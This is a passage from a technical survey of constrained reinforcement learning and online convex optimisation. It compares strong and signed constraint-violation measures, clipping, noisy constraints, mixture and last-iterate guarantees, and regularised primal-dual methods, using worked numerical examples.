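The best safe policy π* then satisfies the estimated constraint, because its optimistic cost is no higher than its true cost, which is at most α. For OptCMDP, this holds under the true transition model, which is one of the models the planner may choose. So the linear programme always has a solution.

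That solution is π_k, and the solver ensures that C̃_k(π_k) ≤ α. Therefore

C(π_k) − α ≤ C(π_k) − C̃_k(π_k), and so [C(π_k) − α]+ ≤ |C(π_k) − C̃_k(π_k)|.

In each episode, the policy can exceed the true threshold by at most the learner's error in estimating the policy's cost. This bound does not depend on earlier or later episodes.

The argument for reward is similar. The planner could have chosen π*, so the planned reward R̃_k(π_k) is at least R(π*), and so the shortfall [R(π*) − R(π_k)]+ is at most |R̃_k(π_k) − R(π_k)|.

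Efroni and colleagues treat these estimation errors as never negative, which is correct for OptCMDP-bonus but not always for OptCMDP. In OptCMDP, the planner may pick a transition model that raises the reward and happens to overstate the cost, which makes the cost error negative. The proof still works with absolute values, because the bound on the summed errors covers them too.

The remaining step is to show that the errors add up to only about √K. The error of an episode equals the sum of the errors at each step, averaged over the states and actions that π_k visits in the true environment (this is a standard identity called the value difference lemma). A wrong estimate for some state therefore matters only if the learner is likely to visit that state, and each visit improves the estimate.

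After n visits to a state-action pair, the error in its estimated cost is of order 1/√n. The transition error has a larger effect. If at most 𝒩 next states are possible, the errors in their probabilities add up to about √(𝒩/n), and each unit of error can change the predicted future cost by up to about H. A visit therefore contributes an error of roughly H√(𝒩/n).

There are SAH combinations of state, action and step, and HK visits in all. The sum of 1/√n over the visits is largest when they are spread evenly, and even then it is at most 2√(SAH × HK). Multiplying by H√𝒩 gives a total of order

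√(SA𝒩H⁴K).

Efroni and colleagues state this bound without the factor A, but evaluating the sum gives that factor, and Kitamura and colleagues include it when they list OptCMDP. The dependence on K is the same either way.

The proof needs only that some policy satisfies the constraints. It does not require a Slater gap, and the result has no factor of one over the gap. However, Stradi and colleagues prove that if an algorithm's violation grows more slowly than √K, its regret bound must depend on the gap.

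### Why a multiplier does not achieve this

A multiplier does not impose the constraint on any single policy. It only reflects the running total of past excesses.

*Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2023) separates two sources of strong regret. Estimation error is the difference between a policy's planned and true reward. Optimisation error is the amount by which the planned reward falls short of the best safe reward. A learner that solves its linear programme exactly has no optimisation error. In the previous section's two-action run, the dual method was given all costs and rewards, so its entire strong regret of 2,450 was optimisation error, which more data would not have reduced.

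Suppose a linear-programming learner runs on the same example and is given everything except the cost of fast. It uses the confidence width from the first section with δ = 0.05, and costs are still free of noise. If the current width is w, the learner's lower bound on the cost of fast is 1 − w, and it plays fast with the highest probability x for which x(1 − w) ≤ 0.5. While w is above 0.5, that probability is 1. Once w falls to 0.5 or below, the probability is 0.5/(1 − w), and the excess over the threshold is 0.5w/(1 − w), which shrinks with the width. The figures for this learner are averages over its random choice of actions.

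| Learner | Episodes | Strong violation | Episodes above the threshold | Above it by 0.1 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dual, costs known | 10,000 | 2,550 | 5,100 | 5,100 |
| Linear programme, one cost unknown | 10,000 | about 1,010 | 10,000 | about 2,700 |
| Dual, costs known | 1,000,000 | 250,500 | 501,000 | 501,000 |
| Linear programme, one cost unknown | 1,000,000 | about 11,800 | 1,000,000 | about 3,600 |

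With a hundred times as many episodes, the dual method's strong violation grows almost a hundredfold and the linear-programming learner's grows about twelvefold. The second increase is more than tenfold because the width contains a logarithm of K. By the end of the longer run, the linear-programming learner exceeds the threshold by only 0.006.

The optimistic learner still exceeds the threshold in every one of the million episodes, because optimism always leaves its estimate of the cost of "fast" a little too low. Someone who counted unsafe episodes, regardless of how far each one exceeded the threshold, would prefer the dual method, which is safe half the time. Strong violation weighs each excess by its size, which is appropriate only if a small excess does little harm.

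The multiplier causes trouble because it carries over from past episodes, and methods that compute it afresh each time can work. Pandit and colleagues show this for contextual bandits, one-step problems in which the learner sees some circumstances, such as a weather forecast, before it acts. In each round, their algorithm sets the multiplier to the lowest value at which the current estimate of the cost is within the budget, up to a cap. If the cost jumps across the budget at that value, as it does between fast and slow, the algorithm mixes the policies on either side of the jump so that the estimated cost equals the budget. In tests that involved choosing among ready-made controllers for a simulated quadrotor and a simulated building, the strong violation was six to nine times lower than that of methods whose multiplier depends on past excesses.

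### The computing cost

In every episode, OptCMDP solves a linear programme with on the order of S²AH variables and as many constraints, while OptCMDP-bonus solves one with on the order of SAH. With 1,000 states, 10 actions and 100 steps, that is about a billion variables for OptCMDP and a million for OptCMDP-bonus. A primal-dual method does not solve such a programme. If the states are camera images, they cannot practically be listed, so the programme cannot be built.

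The smaller programme also has a weaker guarantee. Both bounds contain a term that does not grow with K, and for OptCMDP-bonus it is S²H⁴A(𝒩H + S). In a tiny problem where all four quantities are 5, this term is about 2.3 million, compared with roughly 4,500 for OptCMDP. Since a learner can exceed its threshold by at most H per episode, the OptCMDP-bonus bound is vacuous for about the first 470,000 episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms.

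The large bonus causes this because it can push the predicted total cost of an episode far below zero. Ordinary reinforcement learning would cut off such impossible values at each step of backward induction. Efroni and colleagues did not see how to express this cut-off using occupancy measures, and they left open whether any efficient algorithm could do it.

### Does reward need the strong measure too?

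Cancellation is dangerous when measuring constraint violation, but it is less clearly a problem when measuring reward. If an investor earns more than expected in one episode and less in the next, the extra earnings do offset the shortfall. Müller and colleagues concede this and suggest that, in practice, one may use strong violation for the constraints and signed regret for the reward. However, this relaxation does not improve their own bounds, and they keep the strong measure for both.

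Their defence is a case where surplus reward is worthless. An operator pays the learner for each episode, but never more than the best safe policy would earn, because anything above that may come from forbidden actions. The learner receives the smaller of R(π_k) and R(π*), and its shortfall from R(π*) in each episode is exactly the term summed in strong regret. This arrangement is rather special because the operator would have to know what the best safe policy earns.

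A result of Pandit and colleagues makes the choice less important. They prove it for contextual bandits, but the argument carries over to a CMDP with a Slater gap. As the previous section showed, a policy's surplus over π* is at most λ* times its excess cost, where λ* is the optimal multiplier. The surpluses that signed regret subtracts therefore add up to at most λ* times the strong violation:

strong regret ≤ signed regret + λ* × strong violation.

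In the two-action example λ* is 1, and the two sides of the inequality are equal in both runs of 10,000 episodes. The dual method has a signed regret of −100 and a strong violation of 2,550, which add up to its strong regret of 2,450. The linear-programming learner never earns less than the best safe policy, so its strong regret is zero, which equals its signed regret of about −1,010 plus its strong violation of about 1,010.

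A learner with small signed regret and small strong violation thus has small strong regret, unless λ* is large. λ* can be as large as H divided by the Slater gap, so with one-step episodes and a gap of 0.01, the strong regret could exceed the signed regret by up to 100 times the strong violation. The strong regret bounds for OptCMDP and OptCMDP-bonus don't include this factor because they come directly from the estimation errors.

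## Signed and clipped sums in online convex optimisation

The signed measure comes from online convex optimisation, a simpler problem with no states or transitions. In each of K rounds, the learner picks a point x_k from a convex set. It then sees a convex loss function f_k, which an opponent may have chosen, and incurs the loss f_k(x_k). Its regret is its total loss minus the total loss of the best single point in hindsight. A constraint has the form g(x) ≤ 0 for a convex function g, so g(x) corresponds to expected cost minus threshold. The two-action example fits this form, with x as the probability of playing fast, −x as the loss, and g(x) = x − 0.5.

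### Why a total was enough at first

The standard method, projected gradient descent, takes a step that lowers the latest loss and then moves to the nearest point that satisfies the constraint. Its regret is of order √K, and it never violates a constraint it knows. Mahdavi, Jin and Yang (2011), in *Trading Regret for Efficiency*, wanted to avoid computing that projection. Projecting onto a ball is easy, but projecting onto the feasible set in some applications requires a full eigendecomposition of a matrix in every round. They let the learner choose from a simple ball that contains the feasible set, and required only that its choices satisfy the long-term constraint Σ g(x_k) ≤ 0.

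Their learner knows the constraint in advance and could satisfy it in every round. It violates the constraint only to save computation, and in some uses the individual points do not matter. If the rounds are random training examples, the usual final answer is the average of all the points, and convexity gives

g(average of the x_k) ≤ (1/K) Σ g(x_k).

If the total is zero or less, the final answer is therefore feasible, no matter how unsafe some of the points were. In reinforcement learning, however, the learner actually runs every episode.

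Mahdavi and colleagues prove that gradient descent with a fixed penalty for violations can fail, because either the regret or the violation may grow linearly. Their algorithm adjusts the multiplier as it goes and adds a small quadratic term that keeps it from growing too large. Without constants, their analysis gives

regret + [Σ g(x_k)]+² / √K ≤ √K.

The regret bound of √K follows directly. The violation bound is weaker because regret can be negative. A learner that violates the constraint can beat the best feasible point by a constant amount in every round. If the regret is as low as −K, the squared total violation can be about K^(3/2), so the total violation can be about K^(3/4). With a Slater condition, Yu and Neely (2016) reduced the signed violation to a constant in *A Low Complexity Algorithm with O(√T) Regret and O(1) Constraint Violations*.

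### Squared and clipped sums

*Online Convex Optimization with Hard Constraints* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2022) illustrates error cancellation with a constraint value of −1000 followed by a thousand values of 1. The first round satisfies the constraint by a wide enough margin to offset the violations in all the others.

Yuan and Lamperski (2018), in *Online convex optimization for cumulative constraints*, bound two sums that rule out cancellation: the squared sum Σ [g(x_k)]+² and the clipped sum Σ [g(x_k)]+, which is the strong violation. For a fixed, known constraint, their algorithm has regret and a squared sum of order √K, and a clipped sum of order K^(3/4).

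The squared sum gives little weight to small excesses. Suppose the learner exceeds the constraint by 0.1 in each of K = 10,000 rounds. The squared sum is then 100 = √K, while the clipped sum is 1,000 = K^(3/4). The squared sum can therefore be of order √K even when the learner violates the constraint in every round. Yi, Li and colleagues (2021) point out in *Regret and Cumulative Constraint Violation Analysis for Online Convex Optimization* that the clipped sum is the stricter measure when the constraint function is bounded.

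Yuan and Lamperski also bound the excess in each round by a constant times K^(−1/6), if there is one smooth constraint and the starting point satisfies it. If the constant is 1, the bound is 0.1 after a million rounds.

### The clipping device

Clipping replaces g by [g]+ in the algorithm itself. The larger of two convex functions is convex, so [g]+ is still convex, and the same points satisfy the constraint. Its slope is that of g where the constraint is violated and zero where it holds with room to spare. A method that bounds the signed sum of [g]+ has bounded the strong violation, since there are no negative terms left to offset anything. The usual multiplier update becomes

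λ_{k+1} = λ_k + η [g(x_k)]+,

so the multiplier can only grow.

With the original Lagrangian, any multiplier above 1 makes the learner in the two-action example always play slow. The clipped Lagrangian is x − λ[x − 0.5]+, so lowering x below 0.5 no longer reduces the penalty. Its maximum is at exactly x = 0.5 for every λ above 1, so the multiplier does not need a precise value.

Suppose the dual method again runs for 10,000 rounds with a step size of 0.01, but with clipping and with x free to take any value between 0 and 1. As before, the learner plays fast for 200 rounds, until the multiplier reaches 1. At that point, all x from 0.5 to 1 are equally good choices. If the learner picks fast once more, the multiplier rises to 1.005, and the learner plays x = 0.5 from then on. Its strong violation is about 100, compared with 2,550 without clipping.

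In some methods that use clipping, the multiplier can shrink as well as grow. Yuan and Lamperski set the multiplier in each round to the current excess divided by a small constant, so it rises and falls with the excess. This amounts to a quadratic penalty on the excess. In their toy problem, the clipped method follows the boundary of the feasible set closely, while the unclipped method of Mahdavi and colleagues oscillates around it.

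A Slater condition requires a point where the constraint function is strictly negative. The clipped constraint [g]+ is never negative, so its Slater gap is zero however large the original constraint's gap is, and any bound that contains one over the gap becomes useless. For this reason, Yuan and Lamperski could not apply clipping to an earlier algorithm that had √K bounds on both regret and signed violation.

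The original constraint's gap still helps limit how large the multiplier must be. If λ is above the original problem's optimal multiplier λ*, every unsafe point has a worse clipped Lagrangian value than the best safe point. However, standard proofs use the gap of whichever constraint function the algorithm is given.

Some constraint functions are never negative. In *Optimal Algorithms for Online Convex Optimization with Adversarial Constraints* (2024), Sinha and Vaze train a small neural network to detect card fraud, with the constraint that its total logarithmic loss on fraudulent transactions must stay near zero. That loss cannot be negative, so there is no Slater gap and there are no negative terms to cancel violations.

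### Better rates for fixed and changing constraints

For fixed constraints, Yi and colleagues lowered the strong violation to order K^(1/4), and Guo and colleagues lowered it to a constant, both with √K regret. The method of Guo and colleagues combines clipping with a minimum penalty weight that rises over time. In round k, the total weight on the violation is at least k^(1+ε) for a small ε > 0. Violating the constraint can improve the loss by at most a constant, so the violation in that round is at most of order 1/k^(1+ε), and the total stays bounded however long the learner runs. The method needs no Slater condition, but it requires the learner to see the whole constraint function after the first round, whereas a CMDP learner has only noisy samples of its costs.

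In a harder version of the problem, an opponent chooses a new constraint function g_k in each round and reveals it only after the learner has acted. The comparison point must satisfy the constraint from every round. Mannor and colleagues proved in 2009 that if the point only has to satisfy the constraints in total, no algorithm can keep both regret and violation sublinear. Guo and colleagues achieve √K regret with a strong violation of K^(3/4), and Sinha and Vaze reduce the violation to √K log K with the same regret.

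The proof by Sinha and Vaze depends on the fact that a clipped total never falls. Let Q_k be the strong violation up to round k, after rescaling the losses and constraints. The learner runs gradient descent on f_k + Φ′(Q_k)[g_k]+, where Φ(Q) = exp(Q/(2√K)) − 1 and its derivative Φ′ acts as the multiplier. A standard regret bound for gradient descent with adaptive steps gives

Φ(Q_K) + regret ≤ √(Σ Φ′(Q_k)²) + √K.

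Since Q_k never falls, the last multiplier is the largest. The square root is therefore at most √K Φ′(Q_K), which equals half of exp(Q_K/(2√K)). Subtracting this from both sides leaves

½ exp(Q_K/(2√K)) + regret ≤ √K + 1.

The regret is therefore at most √K + 1. It is also at least −K/2, so the exponential is at most of order K, and Q_K is at most of order √K log K. This bound is much better than the one from Mahdavi and colleagues because a regret of −K limits an exponential of the violation here, but only the square of the violation in their analysis.

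| Source | Constraint | Regret | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahdavi and colleagues | Fixed | √K | K^(3/4), signed |
| Yu and Neely | Fixed, with a Slater gap | √K | Constant, signed |
| Yuan and Lamperski | Fixed | √K | K^(3/4), strong |
| Yi and colleagues | Fixed | √K | K^(1/4), strong |
| Guo and colleagues | Fixed | √K | Constant, strong |
| Guo and colleagues | Changing | √K | K^(3/4), strong |
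| Sinha and Vaze | Changing | √K | √K log K, strong |

The table covers general convex losses. For strongly convex losses, which curve upwards by at least a fixed amount everywhere, Sinha and Vaze reduce the regret to order log K with the same violation bound. *Optimal Anytime Algorithms for Online Convex Optimization with Adversarial Constraints* (Sarkar and Sinha, 2025) gives a version that does not require K in advance.

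Sinha and Vaze also prove that no algorithm can in general reduce either regret or strong violation below order √K, but their proof uses problems with at least as many dimensions as rounds, so it doesn't rule out better bounds in problems with fewer dimensions. Balasundaram, Mahendran and Vaze (2026) report strong violation below order √K, with regret of order √K, in *Breaking the O(√T) Cumulative Constraint Violation Barrier while Achieving O(√T) Static Regret*.

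### Random constraints without a Slater condition

*Constrained Online Convex Optimization without Slater's Condition* (Yu, Lee and Lee, June 2026) extends this approach to constraints drawn at random from a fixed distribution. The comparison point x* now only has to satisfy the constraint on average. It may violate the constraint drawn in some rounds, so [g_k(x*)]+ can have a positive mean. The proof for changing constraints requires [g_k(x*)]+ to be zero.

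Their algorithm for random constraints therefore does not clip. It updates the running total by

Q_{k+1} = Q_k + g_k(x_k) − R_k,

where R_k is a small correction. Without clipping, Q can fall, so the last multiplier may not be the largest. Yu and colleagues choose R_k so that the terms Φ′(Q_k) R_k add up to the troublesome square root and cancel it. The correction must also stay small, because the signed violation equals the final Q plus the sum of all the R_k. They prove expected regret of order √K and expected signed violation of order √K log K, with no Slater condition.

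A second algorithm handles constraints chosen by an opponent. It replaces g_k with [g_k]+ and is otherwise the same. It achieves the same rates for regret and strong violation, with regret again measured against a point that is safe in every round. Subtracting R_k lets the multiplier fall even in this clipped version.

### When the learner sees constraint values through noise

So far, the learner has seen the exact value of the constraint at the point it played. In September 2026, Aggarwal (2026), in *Constrained Online Learning with Noisy Constraint Values*, studied what happens when it sees that value only with random noise. Write v_k = g_k(x_k) for the true value. Besides strong violation, Aggarwal uses two signed measures:

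- Terminal violation is the positive part of the final total, [Σ v_k]+.
- Budget violation is the largest total of v_k over any interval of consecutive rounds, or zero if every such total is negative.

Terminal violation is never larger than budget violation, which is never larger than strong violation. If the values alternate between −1 and +1, the three are 0, 1 and K/2. In Guo and colleagues' example, terminal violation is zero but budget violation is 1,000, because the interval can start after the cautious round.

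Budget violation can be thought of as the smallest battery capacity that covers every withdrawal a learner makes. The battery starts full, loses charge when the learner overspends, and recharges up to its capacity when the learner underspends. Advertising has similar constraints. In *Online Resource Allocation With General Constraints*, Chiefari, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026) enforce spending budgets strictly but allow later rounds to make up for early shortfalls in return on investment.

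Clipping works poorly with noisy values. If the true value is 0 and the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, the positive part of the observation averages about 0.4σ. With σ = 1, a learner exactly on the boundary would record a violation of about 4,000 over 10,000 rounds, although its true violation is zero. Aggarwal's algorithm instead adds up the signed observations and resets the sum to zero whenever it becomes negative. Its expected regret is of order √K and its expected budget violation is of order √(K log K).

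Comparing two problems shows that the logarithm is unavoidable. In both, the learner picks x between 0 and 1 and earns x. In problem A the constraint function is ρ(x − 1), so every point is safe and the best is 1. In problem B it is ρx, so only 0 is safe. The two functions differ only in their constant term, by ρ, and after K rounds the learner knows that term to within about σ/√K. If ρ is of this size, the learner cannot tell the problems apart, and playing near 1 in both gives a violation of about ρK, or σ√K, in B. To keep its regret at √K in A, the learner must almost never play well below 1 there, so it needs strong evidence that it is in B before it does so. This allows ρ, and with it the violation in B, to be larger by a factor of order √(log K).

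If R and B are an algorithm's worst-case regret and budget violation, Aggarwal proves that

R ≥ (K/4) exp(−4B²/(σ²K)), for B up to K/2.

With a million rounds and σ = 1, a regret of 1,000 requires a budget violation of at least about 1,170. Limiting the violation to 1,000 forces a regret of at least 4,600, and limiting it to 500 forces at least 92,000. The same bounds hold for terminal violation.

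The result for strong violation is much worse. Suppose the learner's reward is again x, and let θ be the smaller of σ and 0.5. In the first problem, the constraint function is always x − 0.5, and the learner sees its value with noise of +θ or −θ. In the second, the learner sees exact values, but the constraint function itself shifts by +θ or −θ at random in each round. The observations are the same in both problems, so the learner cannot tell them apart. The best point in the first problem is 0.5, but in the second any point above 0.5 − θ violates the constraint in at least half the rounds on average. Therefore, either the regret in the first problem or the strong violation in the second must be at least θK/3. Even if the learner knows that the noise is Gaussian and what its variance is, no algorithm can keep both regret and strong violation below K^(1−δ) for any fixed δ > 0.

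These results are consistent with the √K bound on strong violation for OptCMDP. In a CMDP, the expected costs are the same in every episode, so the learner can average out the noise. Strong violation depends only on those expected costs. If we judge the shifting problem by its average constraint, it is the same as the fixed one, and 0.5 is safe in both.

### Why clipping does not carry over directly to CMDPs

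The expected cost of a policy is linear in its occupancy measure, so [C(π) − α]+ is convex in it. If the transition probabilities are known, a learner that optimises over occupancy measures can use clipping, but it must handle as many variables as the linear programme. Dual and primal-dual methods avoid this by using r − λc as the reward, which works only because C(π) is a sum of per-step costs weighted by the occupancy measure.

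The clipped cost is not such a sum, because no fixed per-step cost can reproduce it. In the two-action example, the expected value of any fixed cost per action is linear in x. The clipped cost [x − 0.5]+ is 0 for always slow and 0.5 for always fast, so a linear function with those values would give 0.25 for the half-and-half policy, but the clipped cost of that policy is 0.

With the clipped Lagrangian, whether an action adds to the penalty depends on the policy's expected cost across the whole episode, so backward induction no longer applies. It also produces deterministic policies, which could not reach the clipped Lagrangian's maximum in the example, at x = 0.5.

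Clipping each step's cost separately would restore linearity but impose the more pessimistic constraint that Pandit and colleagues warn about. Stradi, Kalupahana and colleagues (2026) note in *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs* that clipping the realised costs makes the violation grow linearly even if the learner plays the optimal strategy in every round. A less drastic option is to let the penalty depend on the current policy. While C(π) stays on one side of the threshold, the clipped cost is either zero or the ordinary excess C(π) − α, so primal-dual methods can avoid the problem.

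## Guarantees for the average policy and for the last policy

Mahdavi and colleagues could accept unsafe points along the way because their final answer was the average of all the points. Many guarantees in constrained reinforcement learning likewise concern an average, called the mixture policy. To play it, one picks one of the K policies from learning at random, each with probability 1/K, and follows it for a whole episode. Its expected cost and reward are the averages over the K policies, so with one constraint

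C(mixture) − α = signed violation / K and R(π*) − R(mixture) = signed regret / K.

If both signed totals grow as √K, the mixture's excess cost and reward shortfall shrink as 1/√K. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe this in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* as the typical guarantee for primal-dual methods. They also show such a method oscillating on a two-armed constrained bandit.

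In the two-action example, an equal mixture of "always fast" and "always slow" has an expected cost of 0.5, equal to the threshold. But half the draws select "always fast", which exceeds the threshold by 0.5. In the dual method's run, 5,100 of the 10,000 episodes were fast, so its mixture has an expected cost of 0.51. This exceeds the threshold by only 0.01, although 51% of the draws select an unsafe policy.

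If the learner draws a new policy before every episode, this mixture behaves like the half-and-half policy, which satisfies the constraint. But if a manufacturer draws one policy for each car and installs it permanently, half the cars exceed the limit on every trip. Lu and colleagues object to mixtures partly because the constraint holds only in expectation over the draw. They also object to the memory that mixtures require. Storing 10,000 neural networks of 100 megabytes each takes a terabyte.

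### Turning the mixture into one policy

A learner that knows the transition probabilities can avoid storing all these policies by computing each policy's occupancy measure, keeping a running average, and converting that average into a single policy by the division described in the first section. The average still satisfies the linear conditions for an occupancy measure, and expected cost and reward are linear in the occupancy measure, so the new policy has the same expected cost and reward as the mixture. In the two-action example, the new policy plays the fast action with probability 0.5.

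Averaging the action probabilities in each state does not work in general. Suppose a driver first chooses a narrow or a wide road and then drives fast or slowly. Driving fast on the narrow road has a cost of 1, and all other choices have a cost of zero. One policy takes the narrow road and drives slowly. Another takes the wide road, but would drive fast on the narrow one if it got there. Both have a cost of zero. Averaging their action probabilities gives a policy that takes the narrow road half the time and drives fast on it half of those times, for an expected cost of 0.25. Averaging their occupancy measures instead gives a policy with a cost of zero, because what the second policy would do on the narrow road has no effect on the average when it never takes that road.

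Averaging policy parameters can also fail, as Tran, Huynh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs*. Suppose the parameter in the two-action problem is the log-odds of playing fast, and three policies play fast with probabilities 0.98, 0.26 and 0.26. Their mixture has an expected cost of 0.5, but the policy with the average log-odds plays fast with probability 0.65.

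If the learner has only estimates of the transition probabilities, errors in those estimates carry over to the averaged policy. The table also needs an entry for every state, action and step, which Kitamura and colleagues consider impractical for large state spaces. Averaging also doesn't change the violations in episodes already played, so the dual learner's strong violation would still be 2,550 even if it computed a perfect average at the end of its run.

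### What a last-iterate guarantee covers

In practice, people usually deploy the policy that the learner has when training ends. A last-iterate guarantee bounds that policy's own reward shortfall and constraint violation. Tran and colleagues give the example of a language model trained to be helpful subject to a limit on harmful responses, where users interact only with the final model.

Researchers use the term "last-iterate convergence" in two ways. Müller and colleagues define it for an infinite sequence of policies, requiring the reward difference R(π*) − R(π_k) and the violation of every constraint to tend to zero. Other results bound the error of the final policy π_K in a run whose length K is fixed in advance, with step sizes chosen for that length.

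This difference probably explains why Müller and colleagues say their proof for unknown environments shows last-iterate convergence, while Kitamura and colleagues list the same algorithm as lacking it. The algorithm sets its parameters according to K, so a longer run ends with a better policy, but the proof does not show that a single run would keep improving forever.

A bound on the last policy π_K alone does not limit constraint violations in the other episodes. A learner could explore for K − 1 episodes without regard to the constraints and then play the best policy it can compute from the data. As K grows, this last policy approaches the optimum, while the strong violation may grow in proportion to K. Müller and colleagues call last-iterate convergence strictly stronger than a regret bound in general. This is true if convergence means that all late policies are good, but not if it means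 that only the final one is.

### Convergence and strong violation

Write v_k for the positive part of the excess in episode k, [C(π_k) − α]+. If v_k tends to zero, the strong violation is sublinear. To see this, choose any small number e > 0. From some episode N onwards, v_k is at most e, and before that it is at most H. Therefore

strong violation ≤ HN + eK.

Once K is larger than HN/e, the average violation per episode is below 2e. Since e can be as small as we like, the average tends to zero.

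But convergence can be extremely slow. If the violation in episode k is v_k = 1/log₂(k + 1), it tends to zero, but the total after K = 1,000,000 episodes is about 54,500, whereas √K is 1,000.

The converse is false. Suppose a learner exceeds the threshold by 1 in episodes 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and meets it exactly in all the others. Its strong violation is at most 1 + log₂K after K episodes, and only 20 after a million. But the violations never stop, and a run that ended at episode 524,288 would end with an unsafe policy.

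Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill (2017), in *Unifying PAC and Regret*, prove a general version of this for ordinary reinforcement learning, where mistakes are losses of reward. For any regret bound that grows without limit, however slowly, there is an algorithm that satisfies it on some problem and still makes infinitely many mistakes. In their medical example, an algorithm with an optimal regret bound could still give infinitely many patients the worst possible treatment. For constraints, a strong violation that stays below a fixed number throughout an endless run would rule this out, because an infinite sum of non-negative terms is finite only if the terms tend to zero. A bound that is constant except for a logarithm would not rule it out, because it still grows without limit.

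Optimistic learners can behave much like the powers-of-two example. Many use a confidence width proportional to √(ln k / n) for an action they have tried n times by episode k. While the learner leaves the action alone, n stays fixed and ln k grows, so the width grows until the action looks promising enough to try again. Each further try requires ln k to grow by a roughly fixed amount, which means k must grow by a roughly fixed factor. The tries therefore become rarer at a rate similar to the powers of two, but they never end. Kitamura and colleagues warn that the standard bonus in constrained problems can cause infinitely many mistakes in this way.

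A bound on signed violation implies neither convergence nor a sublinear strong violation, as the learner that alternates between fast and slow shows.

### Uniform-PAC guarantees

Kitamura and colleagues require a limit on the number of episodes that exceed the threshold by more than e, for every e at once. This requirement is called uniform-PAC, where PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". Dann and colleagues introduced it for rewards, and Kitamura and colleagues apply it to both reward and constraints.

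An ordinary PAC guarantee limits the number of episodes with an error above e, but for only one value of e. It therefore allows a learner to exceed the threshold by e/2 in every episode, which adds up to a strong violation of eK/2 over K episodes. Dann and colleagues note that many PAC algorithms have this kind of persistent error, because they stop learning once they find a policy within e of the best.

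A uniform-PAC guarantee also bounds the strong violation. Suppose that for every e, at most c/e^p episodes exceed the threshold by more than e, where c and p are constants and p is greater than 1. Rank the episodes from worst to best. If the nth worst has an excess of w, then at least n episodes exceed the threshold by more than any number just below w, so n ≤ c/w^p. Therefore

w ≤ (c/n)^(1/p),

and adding this up over K episodes gives a strong violation of order K^(1−1/p). With p = 2, this is √K. Kitamura and colleagues obtain their algorithm's strong bounds of order K^(6/7) from a count of order 1/e^7 in this way.

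The result is weaker if the guarantee holds for only one e, even if the learner can choose it to suit K. Suppose every episode after the first c/e^p exceeds the threshold by at most e. Then

strong violation ≤ Hc/e^p + eK.

The two terms balance when e is proportional to K^(−1/(p+1)), which gives a total of order K^(p/(p+1)). For p = 2, this is K^(2/3) instead of √K. With a million episodes and all constants equal to 1, the best e is about 0.01. The first 10,000 episodes may then each exceed the threshold by 1 and the rest by 0.01, for a total of almost 20,000. A uniform guarantee with the same constants limits the total to 2,000. Dann and colleagues prove that, for rewards, K^(2/3) is the best rate that an ordinary PAC guarantee with p = 2 can give.

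The table compares four learners after a million episodes. Every learner except the first always either exceeds the threshold or meets it exactly.

| Excess over the threshold | Excess of the mixture | Strong violation | Tends to zero | Uniform-PAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.5 and −0.5 in turn | 0 | 250,000 | No | No |
| 1 in episodes 1, 2, 4, 8, … | 0.00002 | 20 | No | No |
| 1/log₂(k + 1) in episode k | 0.0545 | about 54,500 | Yes | No |
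| 1/√k in episode k | 0.002 | about 2,000 | Yes | Yes |

The third learner converges but is not uniform-PAC, because the number of episodes that exceed the threshold by more than e is about 2^(1/e), which grows faster than any polynomial in 1/e. For e = 0.05, this is about a million episodes.

To achieve uniform-PAC guarantees, Dann and colleagues use a width of order √(ln ln n / n), where n is the number of times the learner has tried the action. This width does not depend on the number of episodes, so an action that the learner leaves alone does not become attractive again just because time has passed. The width is based on the law of the iterated logarithm, which describes how far an average can stray over an endless series of observations.

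Dann and colleagues prove that no algorithm can have both a finite limit on mistakes, for small enough e, and sublinear expected regret on all two-armed bandits. Sublinear expected regret requires the learner to keep trying both arms forever, in case its early data misled it. A uniform-PAC guarantee holds only with probability 1 − δ. In the remaining runs, the learner may give up on the better arm for good and lose the same amount in every later episode.

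The guarantee also does not limit when the bad episodes occur. With c = 1 and p = 2, up to four episodes may exceed the threshold by more than 0.5, and one of them may be the millionth. Liu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Uniform Last-Iterate Guarantee for Bandits and Reinforcement Learning*, make this objection for rewards and propose the stronger requirement that each round's error stay below a limit that shrinks over time. They prove that a near-optimal guarantee of this kind implies near-optimal regret and uniform-PAC bounds, but that optimistic algorithms cannot achieve such a guarantee.

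### A strong bound covers every policy played

A strong bound limits the excesses of all the policies played, because a policy that satisfies the constraint can't offset one that violates it, whereas a signed bound limits only the mixture's expected cost. Zuo and colleagues confuse the two when they describe earlier methods with strong bounds of order √K as having "average-iterate convergence" and say that these methods apply only to averaged policies.

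The difference matters when one draws a policy at random. If the strong violation is at most B, then at most B/e of the K policies exceed the threshold by e or more, so the probability of drawing one of them is at most B/(eK). With K = 10,000, B = √K = 100 and e = 0.1, this bound is 10%. For the learner that alternates between fast and slow, the probability is 50%, even though its mixture meets the threshold exactly.

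Zuo and colleagues are right that a strong bound of order √K does not certify the last policy. With B = 100, the policy in episode 10,000 could be unsafe, and if H is below 100, it could exceed the threshold by almost H. Tran and colleagues also note that sublinear strong regret gives a guarantee for the mixture but not directly for the final policy.

Still, strong bounds make it easy to find a single good policy. If the strong regret is also at most 100, at least 80% of the 10,000 policies are within 0.1 of both the threshold and the best safe reward. The learner can pick five episode numbers at random before it starts and save only the policies from those episodes. The probability that none of the five is this good is at most 0.2^5, or about 1 in 3,000. Someone must then test the five to find out which are good. With one-step episodes, estimating the expected cost of one policy to within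 0.05 with 99% confidence takes about 1,060 test episodes, some of which may be unsafe. Regularised primal-dual methods avoid this search by making the learner's policy converge.

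## Regularised primal-dual methods that damp the oscillation

A primal-dual method circles the solution because nothing in the Lagrangian pulls it inwards. Regularised methods add this pull by changing the Lagrangian slightly, so that it has a single saddle point towards which both the policy and the multiplier move. The updates are otherwise almost the same, but the new saddle point is slightly away from the solution of the original problem.

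### Two extra terms

Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs*, add two terms to the Lagrangian, both with the same small weight t > 0. Müller and colleagues carry the idea over to episodes of fixed length. With one constraint, the regularised Lagrangian is

L_t(π, λ) = R(π) − λ (C(π) − α) + t Ent(π) + (t/2) λ².

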